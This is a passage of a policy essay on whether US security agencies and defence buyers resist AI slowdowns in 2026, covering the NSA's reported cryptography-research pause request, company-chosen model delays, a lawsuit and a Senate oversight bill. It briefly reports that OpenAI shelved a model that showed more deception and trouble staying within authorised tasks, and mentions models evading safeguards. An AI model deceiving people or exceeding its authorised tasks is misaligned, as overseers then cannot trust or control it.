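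In the United States, lobbying records and votes show who supported or opposed export restrictions. China publishes nothing comparable, so the exemptions could reflect pressure from companies or a government decision that open models increase China's influence. The government may also want the controls as a bargaining tool. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its export control list while Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business, which gave Beijing a say in the deal. The draft suggests that a government can restrict a favoured industry when it thinks exporting technology helps a rival. Chinese companies would lose revenue as a result, as Nvidia does under American restrictions.

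### Does protecting a lead count as restraint?

Chip controls limit frontier AI in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Smuggling and rented computing power weaken the controls, but Chinese companies wouldn't resort to them if the controls had no effect.

It is much less clear that the controls slow frontier AI overall. Manufacturers can't make enough advanced chips to meet demand, so a chip that Nvidia may not sell to China will probably go to a data centre in the United States or an allied country. The ban then changes who builds the most capable models without much reducing the computing power available to build them. If demand fell and Nvidia had chips to spare, the ban would also reduce total computing power.

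Many of the controls' supporters want this shift. Mast says America "must win the AI arms race", and Scott told the hearing that losing it was not an option. Huang used nearly the same words to defend Nvidia. Warren voted with many of these Republicans on chips, but said at the hearing that she also wants to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" at home. She and Scott can agree on a Blackwell ban because neither wants the Chinese army to have the chips, but they would probably disagree about a limit on American developers.

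## Slowdowns and the security agencies

Defence buyers have more reason to oppose a slowdown than other kinds of restraint, because a slowdown would delay models they plan to use. In the autumn of 2026, two laboratories held back their own models, and campaigners asked a court to stop all frontier development. Reporters also learned that the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked for a pause in one field of research. This is the only one of these cases in which a security agency is known to have been involved, and the companies argued against the pause.

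### The codebreaking request

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the agency's concern to the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

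The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. According to the report, intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results and use them to break encryption (summarised in Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

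OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 5 December in a joint statement that neither mentioned the request nor announced a pause (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had reported these to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

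The companies and the NSA agreed on the remedy. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA had called for an immediate speed-up in moving to newer encryption, and that eight large technology companies backed the call. The two companies and the agency may also have been closer on the research than the statement suggests. The companies said they had restricted access to their findings, much as the NSA reportedly wanted to keep the work within a small team.

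On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). This could be true even if the NSA did make the request, because a pause in codebreaking research would hardly delay the next general model. Outsiders can't check any of these accounts, since the conversations were private and the companies are withholding their methods and exact timeline.

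Defence business doesn't explain how the two companies behaved. OpenAI was supplying the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, yet the NSA reportedly asked both companies for the same thing and they answered together. The NSA's motive is less clear. Fear of theft is enough to explain the request, and no published evidence shows that the agency wanted the discoveries for itself. It would have had a use for them, though, because it breaks codes, and a small team working closely with it would have given it an early look. If that was the motive, the request was meant to move the work into secrecy more than to halt it, much as the 1963 test ban moved nuclear tests underground.

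### Two delays that the companies chose

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, so that the model would more reliably do what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling it "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

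Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how fast AI might advance, think the delay is much smaller in practice. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives their model's median estimate of the delay to dangerous capabilities as two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. If the American lead is six months, a six-week delay is almost a quarter of it, but a three-day delay is less than 2 percent.

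The group expects more from a waiting period between finishing a model and using it to help build better ones. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Median delay until AI fully automates AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
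| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain. The figures for the longer period also depend on the rule starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model, assumptions that Lifland acknowledges are generous.

Some critics doubt Amodei's motives as well as his arithmetic. In June, Anthropic called for the option of a pause a few days after filing confidentially to go public. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that sceptics see such announcements as business strategy. The November delay is a real sacrifice if it sets Anthropic back six weeks, but a setback of three days would make it little more than advertising.

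No defence official is known to have asked for Anthropic's delay or objected to it. The Pentagon had little reason to object, since it had already moved most of its classified AI work to other companies' models. The delay is therefore a poor test of whether defence buyers resist slowdowns.

OpenAI's delay is a better test, because the Pentagon does use its models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so its customers waited only weeks.

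Again, there is no public sign that the Pentagon complained. It wants models that rarely refuse, but an officer who wants a model to follow orders has no use for one that exceeds them, however capable it is. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. It and Anthropic had to reassure governments about risk and investors about growth before they sold shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI had already said on 1 September that it would at first give the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model only to trusted testers.

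If VandeHei's report is right, the government may have caused some of the such delays that look like caution by companies. He writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but names none of the models. Nothing published links GPT-6.1 to this scrutiny, and OpenAI's own explanation is sufficient.

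### The lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. This was the widest slowdown anyone sought that year. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

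All five defendants have sold AI to the Pentagon or agreed to, which is unsurprising because the government buys from the largest developers. The plaintiffs sued them because of the models they build. The companies also have strong commercial reasons to fight the case, and would fight it just as hard without military customers.

Defence demand could still affect the outcome if the plaintiffs asked for an order stopping development before trial. Judges deciding on such orders usually weigh the harm to each side and to the public. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted a lower court's limits on the navy's sonar training off California because it thought the need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm to whales. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the appeals court in Washington was reluctant to interfere with the military's AI supply during a war. Even without a large contract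 or a friendly legislator, the companies could argue that a halt would interfere with that supply, and the government could support them.

### Buyer and guardian

The security agencies behave differently depending on whether they are buying AI or guarding against it. When buying, they want it quickly, as the executive order and national security memorandum of June 2026 showed. Both documents also included some checks. The order called for stronger cyber defences, and Lackey lists the memorandum's four pillars as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

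As guardians, the security agencies want to know what the most capable models can do before others do. The administration started 2026 with little interest in this, but in May Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their powerful models. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a sharp change from pursuing speed without guardrails to beat China. In August the White House and the leading companies settled on a voluntary framework for government reviews of frontier models. Its terms were kept private, which made smaller laboratories unhappy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

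On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

A Senate bill from October would combine the two roles by using the Pentagon's purchases to supervise its suppliers. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the GAIN AI Act on chips, proposed it with Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes its main requirements. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to:

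- disclose who has access to their model weights, and any past cases of a model evading safeguards or acting without being asked;
- confirm at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate;
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours;
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days.

The sponsors want the bill for different reasons. Gillibrand says the Pentagon is about to deploy very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks wants to stop insider threats and keep America's lead. Neither reason requires AI to advance more slowly, and the duties Vincent describes would give the Pentagon information but no power to delay a model.

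Regulating through purchasing also has limits. A company could escape these duties by not selling to the Pentagon, and the bill would probably not cover Anthropic while the Pentagon excludes it. Coverage would also depend on how the government values a deal. OpenAI's 2025 agreement would qualify by its ceiling but not by the money the Pentagon committed at signing.

Still, the bill runs against the usual version of the permanent war economy thesis, in which buying from a company gives officials a reason to protect it. Two senators want to use the purchases as a reason to inspect the company.

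Public evidence probably understates how much the security agencies hold back AI. They publish orders, budgets and contracts when they want AI faster, but they seem to ask in private when they want a model or a line of research held back, and the public finds out months later, if at all.

### What the Super Intelligence Force is for

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, on 4 October 2026. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force will coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. It will also consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Jay Clayton, who oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which reports to Trump and his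 chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around February 2027. Its aims are in tension. One is to prevent "overregulation", according to the headline of AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). But the force also told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

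VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, because no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the best models. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that companies can regulate themselves effectively, but safety and public trust also require them to work with the government.

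The force also includes the Pentagon's buyers, among them Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo justifying the company's exclusion. If the NSA wanted to hold back a model that the Pentagon was waiting for, the two sides could settle the disagreement within the force, and the public might never learn of it.

Melman's theory of state managers helps to explain why security officials might want restraint. He expected officials to extend what they control, and reviewing every powerful model before its release would give them considerably more control. The ambition that led his managers to defend weapons programmes could also lead the NSA's managers to defend a system of controls. But they might want restraint simply because they were alarmed by what the laboratories told them.

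### The race with China

Rivalry with China is the main competing explanation for resistance to slowdowns, and it accounts for some things that defence income can't. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. By then Amodei's company had no Pentagon business to protect, but it did have very large commercial sales, so his view alone doesn't settle which explanation is right.

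Lifland's view is stronger evidence, because his group, the AI Futures Project, sells no models. The group wants the companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and the United States to use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and kept racing, the group would have American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Even supporters of an early pause therefore treat China as a limit on how long a pause can last.

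Amodei and the group mainly disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei seems to believe that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so only an agreement with China could provide enough time.

An agreement would also help to distinguish the two explanations. If Americans resist slowdowns because they fear China, their resistance should weaken once China accepts the same limit. If the resistance comes from a defence constituency, officials and suppliers should keep resisting, as the weapons laboratories kept bargaining for underground tests after Moscow had agreed to a test ban.

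The talks in the autumn of 2026 did not get that far. After Xi Jinping's visit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this promise. Even if both governments keep it, it would limit how armies use AI but would not slow the development of better models.

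Fear of China sometimes supports restraint. It was one reason for the NSA's reported request, since research that nobody has done can't be stolen. OpenAI and Anthropic used the threat from adversaries to argue the opposite. Amodei's delay was partly meant to protect model weights from theft. Rivalry seems to favour slowing down when a discovery is easy to steal and hard to defend against, and speeding up when the aim is a general lead.

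Fear of China makes a slowdown look dangerous and is also a reason to buy defence AI, so it is hard to separate from defence demand. A senator who opposes a pause and votes for more military AI may do both for the same reason.

### A slowdown imposed by law

Congress has not voted on a general slowdown. Amodei wants a law that would let the government block a model's release or its training if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Lifland also supports giving the government this power. Amodei wants a defined procedure, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". VandeHei describes a nearly opposite system, in which officials already stop some models without saying so.

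Defence officials would probably object less to the waiting period than to the power to block training. During the 60 to 90 days, a company could not use its new model to improve later ones, but it could sell the model to the Pentagon immediately. Later models would arrive more slowly, but that loss would be less visible than the effect of an order to stop training, which would delay a particular model that commanders might already be planning for.

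The slowdowns of 2026 don't show how hard the Pentagon would fight such an order. The laboratories chose their own delays, the NSA made its request in private, and the lawsuit is only weeks old. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests it would fight hard, although that dispute was about how the military could use a model it already had.

Defence officials could ask for an exemption from a slowdown, as European governments did with the AI Act. Without an exemption, the Pentagon would have to wait for new models along with banks and law firms.
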